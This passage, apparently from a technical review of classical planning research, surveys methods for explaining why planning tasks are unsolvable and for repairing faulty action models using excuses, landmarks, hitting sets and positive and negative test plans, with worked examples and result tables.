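Removing more facts made little difference to the fast search but usually slowed the optimal search a great deal. Göbelbecker and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of acceptable excuses grows drastically as more facts go missing, which makes it harder to find the best excuse but hardly any harder to find one at all.

They also conclude that planning time scales well with the size of the ring in the Keys tasks, which seems too favorable. Between 5 and 11 rooms, each extra room made the optimal search take about 2.4 times as long. The fast search took eleven times as long with 16 rooms as with 12, and its excuse always cost twice the minimum when there were 6 or more rooms.

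All eight failures of the fast search were in Storage, where the planner can rule out fewer actions in advance. Before it starts searching, a planner normally uses static facts to discard actions that can never apply. If the connections between storage areas never change, it keeps only the movements between connected areas. Once the translation allows new connections, the planner has to keep every conceivable movement and treat each connection as part of the state. With thirty areas that have three neighbours each, that would be 870 movements instead of 90.

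The slowdown affects even tasks that need no excuse. The fast search took 1,384 seconds on the undamaged storage-15 with the change actions added. The paper gives no times for the same tasks without these actions, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also doesn't report how often an excuse restored the deleted facts, which would matter to someone using excuses to debug a model.

### Explaining why the task fails

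An excuse gives a change that would help, but Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* that in complex domains it may not be enough to explain why there was no plan. In their example, a taxi service tells a customer that one taxi can't pick up her and three friends, and suggests two taxis instead. The suggestion solves her problem, but she still doesn't know that a new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers.

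Their alternative is based on the idea that people break a problem into subgoals. The method looks for a subgoal that every plan would have to reach but that the task makes unreachable. An unsolvable task has no plans from which to extract subgoals, so they simplify the task until it has a plan.

To simplify a task, the method deletes chosen facts from the initial state, the goal and every action. Such deletions never invalidate a plan, so if a simplified task is unsolvable, the full task is too. The method considers many combinations of deleted facts and proceeds in three steps:

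1. It starts from the simplest versions that have a plan and looks for the cheapest set of facts to put back so that no plan remains. The cost of a fact is the effort of telling the user about it.
2. It goes back to a slightly simpler version that still has a plan and extracts its landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must make true at some point.
3. It tests these landmarks in order on the unsolvable version, and reports the first that no sequence of actions can reach.

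The method assumes only that the user has in mind some simplified version of the task in which a plan seems possible, so it doesn't need to know exactly what the user knows. Facts that make the simplest version unsolvable also make every more detailed version unsolvable, so the same explanation works for all of them. An earlier version of the work, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), compared such explanations with explanations for a known user. The average amount of information the user had to take in was the same in four of five domains.

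On the Keys task, the method could drop the keys' positions. The robot could then unlock door 1 without fetching a key, so "door 1 is unlocked" is a landmark. With the positions restored, the robot can never reach that landmark. The explanation would be that the robot can't unlock door 1 because both doors out of room 0 are locked and both keys are in other rooms. It correctly leaves out which key fits which door, since the robot would be just as stuck if each key fitted both doors.

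The method can also explain why a particular alternative won't work. In the 2019 paper's example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, and a mission controller asks why it doesn't take the rock from point P4 and the soil from P7. The method requires the plan to include both actions, then explains why the restricted task has no plan. Here the explanation would be that the rover can't get to P4 because it can't cross some of the terrain. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) extends the idea to systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, where the explanation is the earliest waypoint that the system can't reach.

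### Do people prefer these explanations?

Sreedharan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to choose between explanations in an invented conversation. In it, Bob presents a plan for delivering a package, Alice asks why it can't go by aeroplane, and Bob has to explain that the trucks don't have enough fuel to reach the airport.

In one study, with 39 valid responses, participants could choose the unreachable landmark alone, the landmark with one example of a failed plan, or three failed plans. About 95% chose an option with the landmark, including 51% who chose it alone. In the other study, with 60 valid responses, the alternative to the landmark was a single failed plan. About 75% wanted the landmark, including 44% who also wanted the failed plan.

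These results suggest that people like to hear which subgoal is out of reach. They don't show that such explanations are better than excuses, because neither study offered an excuse as an option. The studies also measured which explanation people preferred, not whether they understood the failure better afterwards.

In a separate test, the method found explanations for all 40 tasks within a limit of 100 minutes. The average time per domain ranged from 8 seconds for block stacking to 34 minutes for a rover domain with too little energy. For one of these rover tasks, which had eight goals, the explanation consisted of the facts about energy and two goals that the rover could not achieve.

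Explanations vary widely in how much of the model they leave out. Sreedharan and colleagues roughly measure an explanation's size by how often its facts appear in the domain definition. For block stacking, the average was 11.6, compared with 30.2 for the full model. In a domain about buying goods with limited resources, it was 843, compared with 881, so the user would have to take in almost the whole model.

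### D3WA+, a debugging tool for chatbot designers

*D3WA+* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) builds the same idea into a tool for people who design chatbots. The designer describes what the bot can do, with preconditions and possible outcomes for each action, and a planner assembles the conversations. For a bot that helps a mechanic inspect a car, a description with 8 variables and 7 actions produces a conversation plan with 63 nodes and 272 connections. If the designer forgets something, the older version of the tool might report only that it found no solution.

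D3WA+ instead shows the designer the smallest simplified model that still has no plan. It also takes a plan from the most detailed simplified model that has one and shows where that plan fails in the full model. Finally, it gives a landmark that the bot can't reach. Because the user's reply is unpredictable, one action may have several outcomes, and the tool treats each outcome as a separate action when it looks for explanations.

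In a demonstration with the car-inspection bot, the designer has made two mistakes. No outcome records that the spark plugs have passed, and the user has no way to hand control of the conversation to the bot. The designer finds the spark-plug mistake in the simplified model and corrects it in the full one. The planner now finds conversations, but the user leads all of them. The designer then enters a sample conversation in which the bot takes over. The designer asks why this conversation isn't a solution and gets a new simplified model, which helps to find the other mistake.

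Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues also tested the tool on three chatbots after removing parts of them. The smallest unsolvable models contained 12–15% of the model's conditions for a car-inspection chatbot, about 6% for a data-science assistant, and between 3 and 61 of more than 2,000 conditions for a credit-card adviser. Finding such a model took between 9 seconds and 18 minutes, except for one credit-card task that exceeded the one-hour limit. The researchers call these times suitable for real-time use, which is hard to accept for the slower cases.

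D3WA+ leaves corrections to the designer, who knows what the bot is for. Its developers had not yet tested the tool with a broad group of experienced designers. They criticise excuses for giving no insight into how to fix a specification. That criticism seems too strong if the mistake is a missing fact in the initial state, because an excuse can identify that fact directly. The criticism is fairer if the designer forgot one of an action's effects. An excuse might then be that the spark plugs had already passed inspection, which would hide the faulty action.

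### Combining the two kinds of answer

*Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (Diehl, Chakraborti and Ramirez-Amaro, 2025) uses excuses to decide what a person should teach a robot. The method finds the smallest change to the starting conditions that would let the robot finish a task with what it already knows. The person then demonstrates only how to bring about that change. In tests that included a pilot user study, this cut demonstration time by 61%.

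Explanations by simplification are more useful for finding which parts of a task conflict, especially when the user has misunderstood the task or the model is wrong. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning assistant that lists conflicting goals when a user asks why a task is unsolvable, and lists goals to give up when the user asks how to make it solvable.

The two answers are also connected mathematically. Welt, Santos Teixeira and Glimm (2023) prove in *Computing Minimal Unsolvable and Maximal Solvable Abstractions of Planning Problems* that any set of facts whose deletion makes a task solvable contains at least one fact from every minimal unsolvable simplification. A simplification is minimal unsolvable if it is unsolvable but removing any further fact would make it solvable.

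Their example has five facts, a, b, c, g and g′, and only b is true at the start. The goals are g and g′. One action needs a and b and produces c and g. The other needs c, produces g′ and deletes g. The task has no plan because nothing produces a. It has two minimal unsolvable simplifications, one with the facts a and g and the other with a, c and g′. Deleting a alone makes the task solvable, and it is the only minimal deletion that keeps both goals.

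This identifies *a* as the obstacle but doesn't determine whether to add it to the initial state or drop it from the action's preconditions. Welt, Santos Teixeira and Glimm leave that choice to the engineer.

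## How can action definitions be repaired without an example plan?

Changing the initial state does not always make up for a mistake in an action. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) describes a barman whose action for washing a glass lacks the effect that the glass becomes clean. A glass must be clean before the barman can fill it, and filling it makes it dirty. Adding "the glass is clean" to the initial state lets the barman fill it once, but a task that requires filling it again still has no plan.

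The methods in this section can change the model itself, and they receive little or nothing besides the unsolvable task, in particular no plan that ought to work. The trouble is that many changes make a task solvable. The crudest is to add the goal to the effects of an action that is already applicable.

### Inserting effects during the search

Gragera and colleagues assume that the given model differs from an unknown correct one only by missing effects. The actions have the right names, parameters and preconditions, and the effects they already have are right too. As in the 2010 translation for excuses, the method creates a new planning task with extra steps that make the changes. Here the extra steps come in the middle of the plan, straight after the action they repair:

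1. The planner applies an ordinary action, which then stays open. No other ordinary action can start until it closes.
2. If the action needs a repair, a step called fix links a predicate to it as a new effect.
3. A step called add-fix then makes a fact with that predicate true, or del-fix makes one false. The fact can mention only objects that the action is using.
4. A step called close ends the action. Later uses of the action can repeat the effects already linked to it, but the planner can't link new ones.

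Suppose the barman's glass starts out dirty and he needs it clean twice. With the costs that Gragera and colleagues use, the relevant part of the plan looks like this:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wash the glass | 0 |
| fix: link "clean" to washing | 30 |
| add-fix: this glass is now clean | 0 |
| close | 5 |
| Fill the glass, then pour it into the shaker | 0 |
| Wash the glass again | 0 |
| add-fix: this glass is now clean | 0 |
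| close | 5 |

The total is 40, and the repair is the pair in the fix step: washing gains the effect "clean".

Gragera and colleagues prove that the new task always has a plan if their assumption holds. The proof relies on the crudest kind of repair, because the extra steps can add any facts, "including the goals". They also prove that the repair taken from a plan makes the original task solvable, but this proof is very short and seems to have a gap. In the published encoding, the planner may use a linked effect at one point in the plan and skip it at another, whereas a real effect would happen every time the action is used. Extra true facts do no harm if preconditions only require facts to be true, but a deletion that happens every time could break the plan.

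### How the costs rank repairs

Many repairs are possible, so the costs largely determine which one is chosen. Gragera and colleagues set these costs by trial and error and used the same values in every domain.

| Choice | Cost |
|---|---|
| Closing a repaired action, at each use | 5 |
| First new effect on an action | 30 |
| First new effect, if the action already deletes facts with that predicate | 50 |
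| Another new effect on the same action | 250 |
| Another new effect, if the action already deletes facts with that predicate | 450 |
| Making a goal fact true | 150 extra |

Deletions also carry a penalty, because a planner that finds a path blocked should look for another path before making the obstacle vanish. The paper doesn't list the penalty's value.

In the barman task, adding the goal to some action would cost at least 30 + 150 + 5 = 185, much more than the correct repair. But if one action lacks two effects, restoring both costs at least 285, more than adding a single goal fact to some other action. The goal penalty applies to each goal fact separately, so it gives the least protection against such incorrect repairs in tasks with only one goal fact.

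The costs give little guidance on which action should receive an effect. It makes more sense to add "clean" to washing than to putting the glass down, but the first new effect costs 30 on either action. Adding it to filling the glass would cost 50, because that action already deletes "clean".

The method can't add or remove preconditions, remove existing effects, give an action another parameter or create new actions. Gragera and colleagues remark that an excessive precondition can be treated as a missing effect, since some action could be changed to satisfy it. The warehouse task from the first section, where aisle-clear is missing and the robot can only announce itself, shows the danger of this. The lowest-cost repair, at 35, adds aisle-clear as an effect of announcing the robot.

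This happens when the task is written with four plain facts. If the model uses schemas and announce has only the robot as a parameter, announce can't have an effect on an aisle, so the method finds no repair. That restriction blocks many silly repairs, but only because of how someone happened to write the parameters.

### Results on damaged models

To test the method, Gragera and colleagues took seven planning-competition domains with between 3 and 12 actions and deleted up to four effects at random. Each deletion had to make the task unsolvable. This gave 278 tasks, each with a time limit of 30 minutes. An optimal search found a repair for 153 of them (55%), and a faster search that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost repair found one for 249 (90%). The optimal search took less than three seconds on about half of the tasks it repaired, and the faster search did so on about two thirds.

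Because the researchers knew the original models, they could check the repairs against them. Precision is the share of inserted effects that were correct, and recall is the share of deleted effects that the repair restored. The strict measure counts an effect as correct only if it is on the right action, while the lenient measure accepts the right predicate on any action. The table gives average precision for tasks with two deleted effects.

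| Domain | Solved, optimal | Strict, optimal | Lenient, optimal | Solved, fast | Strict, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 5 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 of 10 | 0.95 |
| Blocksworld | 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 of 10 | 0.95 |
| Satellite | 6 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Childsnack | 2 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Goldminer | 10 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 10 of 10 | 0.10 |
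| Rovers | 5 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Barman | 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |

The optimal search looks very accurate in some domains, but its scores cover only the tasks it finished, which in Childsnack were two out of ten.

Goldminer is the clearest failure. Its tasks have a single goal with no arguments, so a repair can add it to any action, and the optimal plan added only that goal as an effect even when several actions were broken. Lenient recall was exactly 0.33 with three deleted effects and 0.25 with four, which is what one correct predicate per task would give. In most cases the random damage had removed the effect that achieves the goal, so the repair added the right predicate, but usually to the wrong action.

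These experiments also favour the method because the researchers introduced only the kind of mistake it assumes. It would be useful to test it when the real mistake is an extra precondition.

### Deleting variables

Welt and colleagues also start from only an unsolvable task. Their method looks for the smallest set of non-goal variables whose deletion makes the task solvable. Deleting a variable removes it from the initial state and from every precondition and effect. The method therefore never adds an effect to an action, so an action can produce a goal fact only if it already did so in the original task.

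Their example has five true-or-false variables: x, y, z, p and q. Only x is true at the start, and the goals are p and q. The first action needs x and y, and makes z and p true. The second needs z, makes q true and makes p false. Nothing makes y true, so neither action ever becomes applicable. The algorithm may run as follows:

1. It first tries deleting nothing, which fails. It then enlarges this failed set for as long as the task stays unsolvable. Deleting x still fails, but deleting x and y works, so it stops at x. Every successful deletion must then include y or z.
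2. It picks the smallest set that meets this requirement, for instance z alone. That fails, and so does deleting x and z together. Every successful deletion must therefore include y.
3. The smallest set that meets both requirements is y alone. Deleting it works, and the plan is the first action, the second, and then the first again to restore p.

At each stage the algorithm proposes a minimum hitting set, which is a smallest set that includes at least one variable from every recorded requirement. If the proposal works, no smaller deletion can work, because it would miss some requirement. Enlarging the failed sets saves time because each failure would otherwise rule out almost no further candidates, and the algorithm would end up trying every subset in order of size. In the worst case it still has to try them all.

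Welt and colleagues compared the algorithm with plain enumeration of subsets on tasks adapted from a 2016 competition for detecting unsolvability. They describe 475 tasks in nine domains, though the tasks in their results by domain add up to 388. Of these, the new algorithm solved 329 within its 2,000-second time limit, and enumeration solved 50. In one domain, over-tpp, the new algorithm solved 54 of 66 tasks, averaging 200 planner calls, while enumeration solved 11, averaging 1,646. Enumeration found no corrections larger than about 12 variables, but it was sometimes faster for very small ones.

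Even the smallest sufficient deletion can be very large. In the solved tasks, the average correction removed between 23% and 60% of the variables, depending on the domain. The researchers built the tasks to require corrections of different sizes, so these figures don't show how large a correction a typical modelling mistake would need. They note that the competition tasks may not reflect the mistakes people make, and that as far as they know, nobody has collected a set of real ones.

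In the warehouse task, the single smallest correction is to delete aisle-clear. The robot may then enter whether or not the aisle is clear, and the model can no longer represent the difference. This is a blunter change than removing one precondition from one action, and Welt and colleagues acknowledge that methods with smaller edits are more precise. Their method also works on grounded tasks, so it could delete "aisle 7 is clear" but keep the same condition for every other aisle. That change is awkward to write back into a schema that covers all the aisles.

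### Knowing only the first and last state

*Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) presents FAMA, a system that learns action definitions from records of past behaviour. It needs only a complete first state, at least part of the last state, and the names and parameters of the actions. The user may also supply a partly written model for it to complete. Bercher and colleagues point out that completing such a model from this minimal input amounts to repairing an unsolvable task, with the last state as the goal.

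FAMA also gives the problem to a planner, but it separates writing the model from using it. The plan first inserts preconditions and effects, then applies the resulting actions, and finally checks the last state. The model is fixed once the first action has been applied, so an action has the same effects every time it is used.

In an example with blocks, the user defined picking up, putting down and unstacking, but the definition of stacking is empty. The record contains the first and last states and two of the four actions in between. FAMA's plan first adds two preconditions and five effects to the definition of stacking, then turns a two-block tower upside down with four actions, and finally checks the result.

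The number of candidate models grows exponentially with the number of facts that could appear in an action. Each fact can be absent, a precondition, a precondition that the action also deletes, or an add effect, so an action with n candidate facts has 4ⁿ possible versions. Picking up a block involves five candidate facts and so has 1,024 versions, while stacking involves eleven and has 4,194,304.

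Aineto and colleagues prove that every plan for their translated task yields a model consistent with the record, and that a plan exists for every consistent model. The true model is therefore among the possible answers, but so is every other consistent model. They warn that with scarce data FAMA may swap the definitions of stacking and unstacking, or merge several actions into one. In the extreme case, a single action goes straight from the first state to the last.

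In the warehouse task, suppose the only recorded fact about the last state is that the robot is in the aisle. The shortest plan for FAMA adds the effect at-aisle to announce, applies announce and checks the result, so announcing itself moves the robot. It helps somewhat to record also that the robot has left the dock. Announce must then delete at-dock as well, so this plan is no shorter than one in which announcing clears the aisle and the robot enters normally.

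Preconditions are harder to learn than effects, because adding one never makes it easier to reach the last state. FAMA's planning step has trouble learning preconditions that an action doesn't delete, which include static facts such as aisle-clear. The system therefore goes through the finished plan and adds as a precondition any fact that was true every time the action took place. If the action was used only once or twice, this could easily add facts that were true by coincidence.

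Aineto and colleagues also define the closest consistent model, the one that explains the records with the fewest insertions and deletions to a given model. They introduce it to evaluate learned models, but it would also serve as a repair. Unlike FAMA's basic procedure, this approach can remove a precondition. Counting edits still doesn't identify a single best repair in the warehouse case, where three repairs need one edit each: enter loses the precondition aisle-clear, announce gains the effect aisle-clear, or announce gains the effect at-aisle.

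### Dynamic logic and task hierarchies

Herzig and colleagues treat the choice of what to change as a problem in logic. They use a language in which the basic programs set one variable to true or false, and larger programs combine these with tests, sequences, choices and repetition. Their example is a robot locked out of a room with the key inside. Opening the door requires the robot and the key to be on the same side, and entering requires an open door. The formula

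⟨(open ∪ enter)\*⟩ InR

is true in a state if some sequence of opening and entering can put the robot in the room. A task is solvable if this formula is true in its initial state.

Every formula in the language is equivalent to one without programs. In this example, the equivalent formula is "the robot is inside, or the door is open, or the key is outside". The smallest changes to the initial state that satisfy it each alter one variable. Excluding changes to the robot's position leaves two options, opening the door or putting the key outside.

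To change the goal, the method runs the actions backwards. The new goal consists of the states reachable from the initial state that are closest to the old goal. In the example, the robot cannot perform any action, so the only reachable state is the initial one, and the new goal is to stay outside.

Changes to the actions are the most restricted of the three. The availability facts described in the second section let a repair add actions from a prewritten list, but not edit them. A repair can't add an action that simply produces the goal unless that action is on the list, but the list may contain nothing useful. Bercher and colleagues know of no implementation of this framework, and they consider adding actions closer to model learning than to repair.

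Another approach leaves the actions unchanged and instead changes how a planner may combine them. In hierarchical planning, rules called methods break a large task, such as "deliver the package", into smaller ones, and a sequence of actions counts as a plan only if these methods can generate it. A task can therefore be unsolvable because a method omits a step, such as driving between loading and unloading the package. As Bercher and colleagues describe, Xiao and colleagues (2020) repair such methods by first letting the planner insert actions anywhere, then deciding which methods should contain the inserted actions. A preference model supplied by the user indicates which methods are more likely to be incomplete. Because every inserted action keeps its own preconditions and effects, this repair can't simply add the goal to an action's effects. It could still remove a restriction that the modeller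 deliberately built into the hierarchy.

### Adding tasks and observations

Gragera and colleagues concede that their 2023 method, which bases a repair on one task, may produce a repair that fits only that task. *One Repair to Rule Them All* (Gragera and Muise, 2024) therefore uses several tasks that share a model. It finds a repair for each task separately, then searches for one model that makes them all solvable. This can expose a repair that is too narrow. For example, if a repair makes the glass become clean when the barman puts it down, a task in which he has to keep holding the glass may remain unsolvable.

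Observed actions are another source of evidence. *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 translation to accept any number of observed actions, including none. The paper reports that observations improved the quality of repairs and that the method generally performed well against earlier repair and learning methods. For example, if someone saw the barman wash a glass and refill it immediately, the effect "clean" must come from washing the glass, not from putting it down.

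Neither kind of evidence can show that a model permits too much. Suppose a model is correct except for a loosening edit that makes announcing the robot clear the aisle. It keeps every plan that the correct model has, so it passes any test that only requires a task to have a plan or an observed sequence to be possible. To rule it out, someone has to supply an example that should fail, such as one where the robot announces itself and the aisle stays blocked.

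## How do plans known to work or fail guide a repair?

People who maintain a planning model often know not only that a task should be solvable, but also that certain plans work or fail. A barman knows that he can wash a used glass and fill it again. A warehouse operator may remember that the robot once announced itself and still couldn't enter the aisle. The methods in this section use such knowledge as evidence. A positive plan is a sequence of actions that the repaired model must accept, and a negative plan is one that it must reject.

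Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, compare a positive plan to the test cases that programmers write for their code. Their method takes a model, a task and a plan that works in reality but not in the model, and looks for the smallest set of edits that makes the plan work. If size didn't matter, the method could always delete every precondition in the plan and add the goal to the effects of the last action.

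### From a failed step to a repair

The method repeats three steps:

1. It applies the current set of edits, which is empty at first, and simulates the plan until an action has an unmet precondition.
2. It lists every edit that could help to cure this failure. The failed action could lose the precondition, or an earlier action could gain the missing fact as an add effect. If an earlier action deletes the fact, that delete effect could go. The search runs backwards through the plan and stops at the most recent action that deletes the fact. The resulting list is a conflict, and every successful repair must contain at least one edit from it.
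3. It chooses a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every conflict found so far, and starts again.

The method stops when the plan runs to the end and reaches the goal. Step 3 solves the same minimum hitting set problem that Welt and colleagues solve when they delete variables, and likewise guarantees that no smaller repair exists. The test in each round is much easier, though, because this method only has to simulate one given plan, while Welt and colleagues have to run a planner to find out whether any plan exists.

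An invented extension of the barman task shows how conflicts combine. The glass starts out dirty, and the wash action is again missing its effect "clean". Filling and shelving the glass both require it to be clean, and filling makes it dirty. The positive plan is to wash the glass, fill it, empty it, wash it again and shelve it.

| Round | Edit tried | Action that fails | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
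| 1 | none | fill | fill no longer needs "clean"; **wash adds "clean"** |
| 2 | fill no longer needs "clean" | shelve | shelve no longer needs "clean"; **wash adds "clean"**; empty adds "clean"; fill adds "clean"; fill no longer deletes "clean" |
| 3 | wash adds "clean" | none | |

After round 1, two single-edit repairs are possible, and the method happens to try the wrong one. After round 2, only one edit appears in both conflicts, and it is the correct repair. Patching each failure where it occurs would have taken two edits.

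Counting edits therefore works best when one mistake causes several failures, so a plan that depends on the missing effect in several ways is better evidence than a short one. If the plan had stopped after the barman filled the glass, the two repairs from round 1 would have tied.

### Edits to schemas

An edit to an action schema affects all its instances, so if washing gains the effect "?g is clean", washing any glass makes that glass clean. The plan names particular objects, and the method matches them with the schema's parameters to find which edits would help at each step.

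An edit can mention only the schema's own parameters, so no new effect could make washing glass 1 also clean glass 2. Such limits can make a repair larger. In Lin and colleagues' main example, the smallest repair has two edits when the actions are written without variables and three when they are written as schemas.

Preconditions can also require a fact to be false, in which case an edit that fixes one step can block another. Suppose the plan soaks the glass straight after washing it, and the model allows soaking only for glasses that aren't clean. Adding the effect "clean" to washing then makes soaking impossible. The method records this as a conditional conflict, meaning that a repair that adds this effect must also remove the precondition from soaking. The conflict doesn't apply to repairs that leave out the first edit.

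A user can also supply several tasks with one plan each. The method then extracts one conflict per failing plan in each round and looks for a single set of edits that makes all the plans work.

### Speed and accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested the method on flawed versions of 38 standard planning domains. They chose 10%, 30% or 50% of the action schemas in each domain and gave each chosen schema one random error: an extra precondition, an extra effect or a missing effect. This produced 5,460 pairs of a flawed domain and a plan. The method found a smallest repair within half a second for every pair except one, which took more than a second. A second set of 243 flawed domains, each with several plans, took longer on average.

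The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, but these times are short enough for someone editing a model. They may make the method look slightly faster than it is. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026), in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, reran the method on 4,655 of the pairs, using one processor core and 3.5 GB of memory, and it failed to finish within a minute on 32 of them. They also found that 1,499 pairs, about a third, needed no repair because the plan worked despite the errors, so the method only had to simulate each of those plans once.

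A smallest repair isn't always the right one. In the 2023 experiments, 73% of the repairs for single plans undid an error that the researchers had introduced, as did 76% of those for domains with several plans. Lin and colleagues don't treat these figures as a measure of quality, because a real modeller doesn't know where the errors are and can only judge whether a suggestion is plausible. They envisage users rejecting implausible edits and running the method again. That seems reasonable for a tool that makes suggestions, but the figures matter to anyone who plans to apply the repairs without checking them.

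### Why positive plans favour permissive models

A positive plan fails only when some condition is unmet, so removing a precondition can never harm it and adding one can never help. Lin and colleagues therefore exclude added preconditions from the permitted edits. When preconditions only require facts to be true, every remaining edit loosens the model, so the repaired model accepts every plan that the flawed model accepted.

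Errors that make the model too permissive go unnoticed, as they do with observed actions. If the modeller forgot that entering the aisle requires it to be clear, no positive plan can reveal the mistake.

Positive plans can also lead a repair to remove a correct precondition. Suppose an aisle was clear one day but the robot's sensors missed this, so the fact aisle-clear is absent from the initial state. The robot entered the aisle, and someone supplies that one-step plan as evidence. The plan has no earlier action that could have made aisle-clear true, and the method can't change the initial state, so the conflict contains only one edit, removing aisle-clear from the preconditions of enter. The evidence is accurate and the repair is the smallest possible, but the repaired model lets every robot enter every blocked aisle.

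When preconditions can require facts to be false, a repair may add a delete effect to make the given plan work, and this effect may break other plans. Bercher and colleagues warn that such a repair can change the set of valid plans in unpredicted ways, and they suggest that a user might want to require that the set only grows.

Some methods do add preconditions based on positive plans. An earlier method, from *Refining Incomplete Planning Domain Models Through Plan Traces* (Zhuo, Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2013), starts from a model with missing preconditions and effects and a set of plans known to be correct. It turns the problem into weighted satisfiability, in which a solver looks for the truth values that maximize the total weight of the satisfied conditions. As Bercher and colleagues point out, it can only add preconditions and effects, so it can't correct a precondition that is too strict.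 Since the plans would work just as well without the extra preconditions, the reason for adding them presumably has to come from the weights.

Zhuo and colleagues also learn macro-actions, which are fixed sequences of actions that the planner treats as one action. Macro-actions usually speed up planning, but here the researchers use them to make plans more likely to work when the model is still imperfect.

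### Plans that must fail

*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extends the hitting-set method to negative plans. The user has to say which step fails. Lin and colleagues consider this realistic in robotics, where software often checks each movement separately and can report, for instance, that the arm can't reach an object. The steps before the failure must still work, so each negative plan also contains a shorter sequence that the model has to accept.

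The permitted edits now include adding preconditions. In each round, the method simulates the negative plan with the current edits. If an earlier step fails, it treats the steps before the intended failure as a positive plan and builds a conflict in the old way. If the step that should fail is still applicable, the method considers each fact in turn:

- If the fact is a precondition of the step, and therefore true at that point, an edit can make it false. The action that most recently added the fact could stop doing so, or a later action could delete it.
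- If the fact is false at that point, making it a precondition is enough to block the step.
- If the fact is true but not a precondition, blocking the step takes two edits, one to add the precondition and one to make the fact false. The conflict lists only the new precondition, because every such pair includes it. Later rounds find the other edit.

In the model at the end of the previous section, announcing the robot clears the aisle, which is wrong. In the negative plan for this case, the robot starts at the dock with the aisle blocked, announces itself, and then tries to enter, which should fail. The conflict contains four edits if we ignore preconditions that require a fact to be false. The table lists these edits and shows how each affects a positive plan with the same two steps that starts with a clear aisle.

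| Edit | Negative plan fails at step 2 | Positive plan works |
|---|---|---|
| announce no longer adds aisle-clear | yes | yes |
| announce deletes at-dock | yes | no |
| enter requires at-aisle | yes | no |
| enter requires announced | no | yes |

The negative plan alone would leave three one-edit repairs, two of them absurd. Adding the positive plan leaves only the correct one. The two plans are good evidence because their starting situations differ in exactly one fact, so the repair has to involve that fact. Without the number of the failing step, the method could have made aisle-clear a precondition of announce, which would stop the robot from announcing itself at a blocked aisle.

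Bercher and colleagues describe a method by Sreedharan and Katz (2023) that automatically collects failed plans to use as evidence. It starts with a model that accepts every plan that works, and probably many that don't. A planner generates a varied set of plans, a simulator tests them, and for each failure the method adds a precondition or removes an effect.

### What negative plans add

Lin and colleagues compared the 2025 method with the 2023 method on 15 domains with random errors, some making a domain too permissive and some too strict. They used a planner to find plans that worked only in the original domain or only in the damaged one. Because a domain often has several smallest repairs and the solver picks one at random, they ran each method five times. In the table, precision and recall cover every kind of edit, not just inserted effects.

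| Domain | Positive / negative plans | Precision with both | Precision, positive only | Recall with both | Recall, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2 / 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tetris | 5 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tidybot | 4 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Logistics (2000) | 28 / 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Thoughtful | 15 / 2 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
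| Woodworking (2008) | 30 / 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Negative plans raised recall in 14 of the 15 domains and left it unchanged in the other, and average recall rose from 0.26 to 0.44. In the published figures, precision was higher in five domains, equal in three and lower in seven, and its average fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67, although Lin and colleagues write that it was higher in more than half of the domains. They attribute the lower values to the solver's random choices. Another possible reason is that many different new preconditions can block the same negative plan, which gives the solver more wrong edits to choose from.

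Even with both kinds of plan, the repairs left more than half of the errors in place on average. In Tidybot, every edit was correct, but 83% of the errors remained. A repaired model can pass all its tests and still contain errors that the tests don't cover. The method also ignores what the names of actions and facts mean. This may be why the best language model tested on similar tasks in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) matched the original domains more closely, though its repairs didn't satisfy all the test plans.

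The 2025 method is slower because it has more edits to consider. It repaired almost all the domains within 100 seconds, and many in less than ten.

The strongest evidence for using negative plans comes from three handcrafted tests. In one, Lin and colleagues took a block-stacking domain and removed the condition that a block must be clear before a robot can pick it up, unstack it or stack another block on it. In the others, they removed conditions about whether the robot's hand is empty, along with the effects that make it empty again. The method undid every error and made no other changes when it had both positive and negative plans. With positive plans alone, it found nothing to repair in two of the three domains, because every real plan still worked there.

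### Plans with gaps

Writing out a full test plan can be tedious, especially if only a few details matter. *Repairing Planning Domains Based on Lifted Test Plans* (Bavandpour, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) lets the user leave variables in a positive plan, such as "wash ?g, then fill ?g". The plan must work in the repaired model for at least one choice of objects. As Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot describe, the method fills in the plan one step at a time and tracks the edits that each partial plan needs, until a complete plan reaches the goal.

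The method treats every gap as a separate variable, even if the user gave two gaps the same name. The completed plan could therefore wash one glass and fill another when the user meant the same glass.

Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot instead give the whole problem to a constraint solver. The solver jointly chooses which edits to make, which objects fill the gaps and which earlier effect satisfies each precondition. It first allows no edits, then one, then two, until it finds a solution. They compared the methods on 440 tasks, 207 of which needed no repair, with plans of up to 15 steps. The table shows how many tasks each method solved within 15 minutes.

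| Share of objects left open | 2025 method, complete search | 2025 method, faster incomplete search | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 275 | 288 | 440 |
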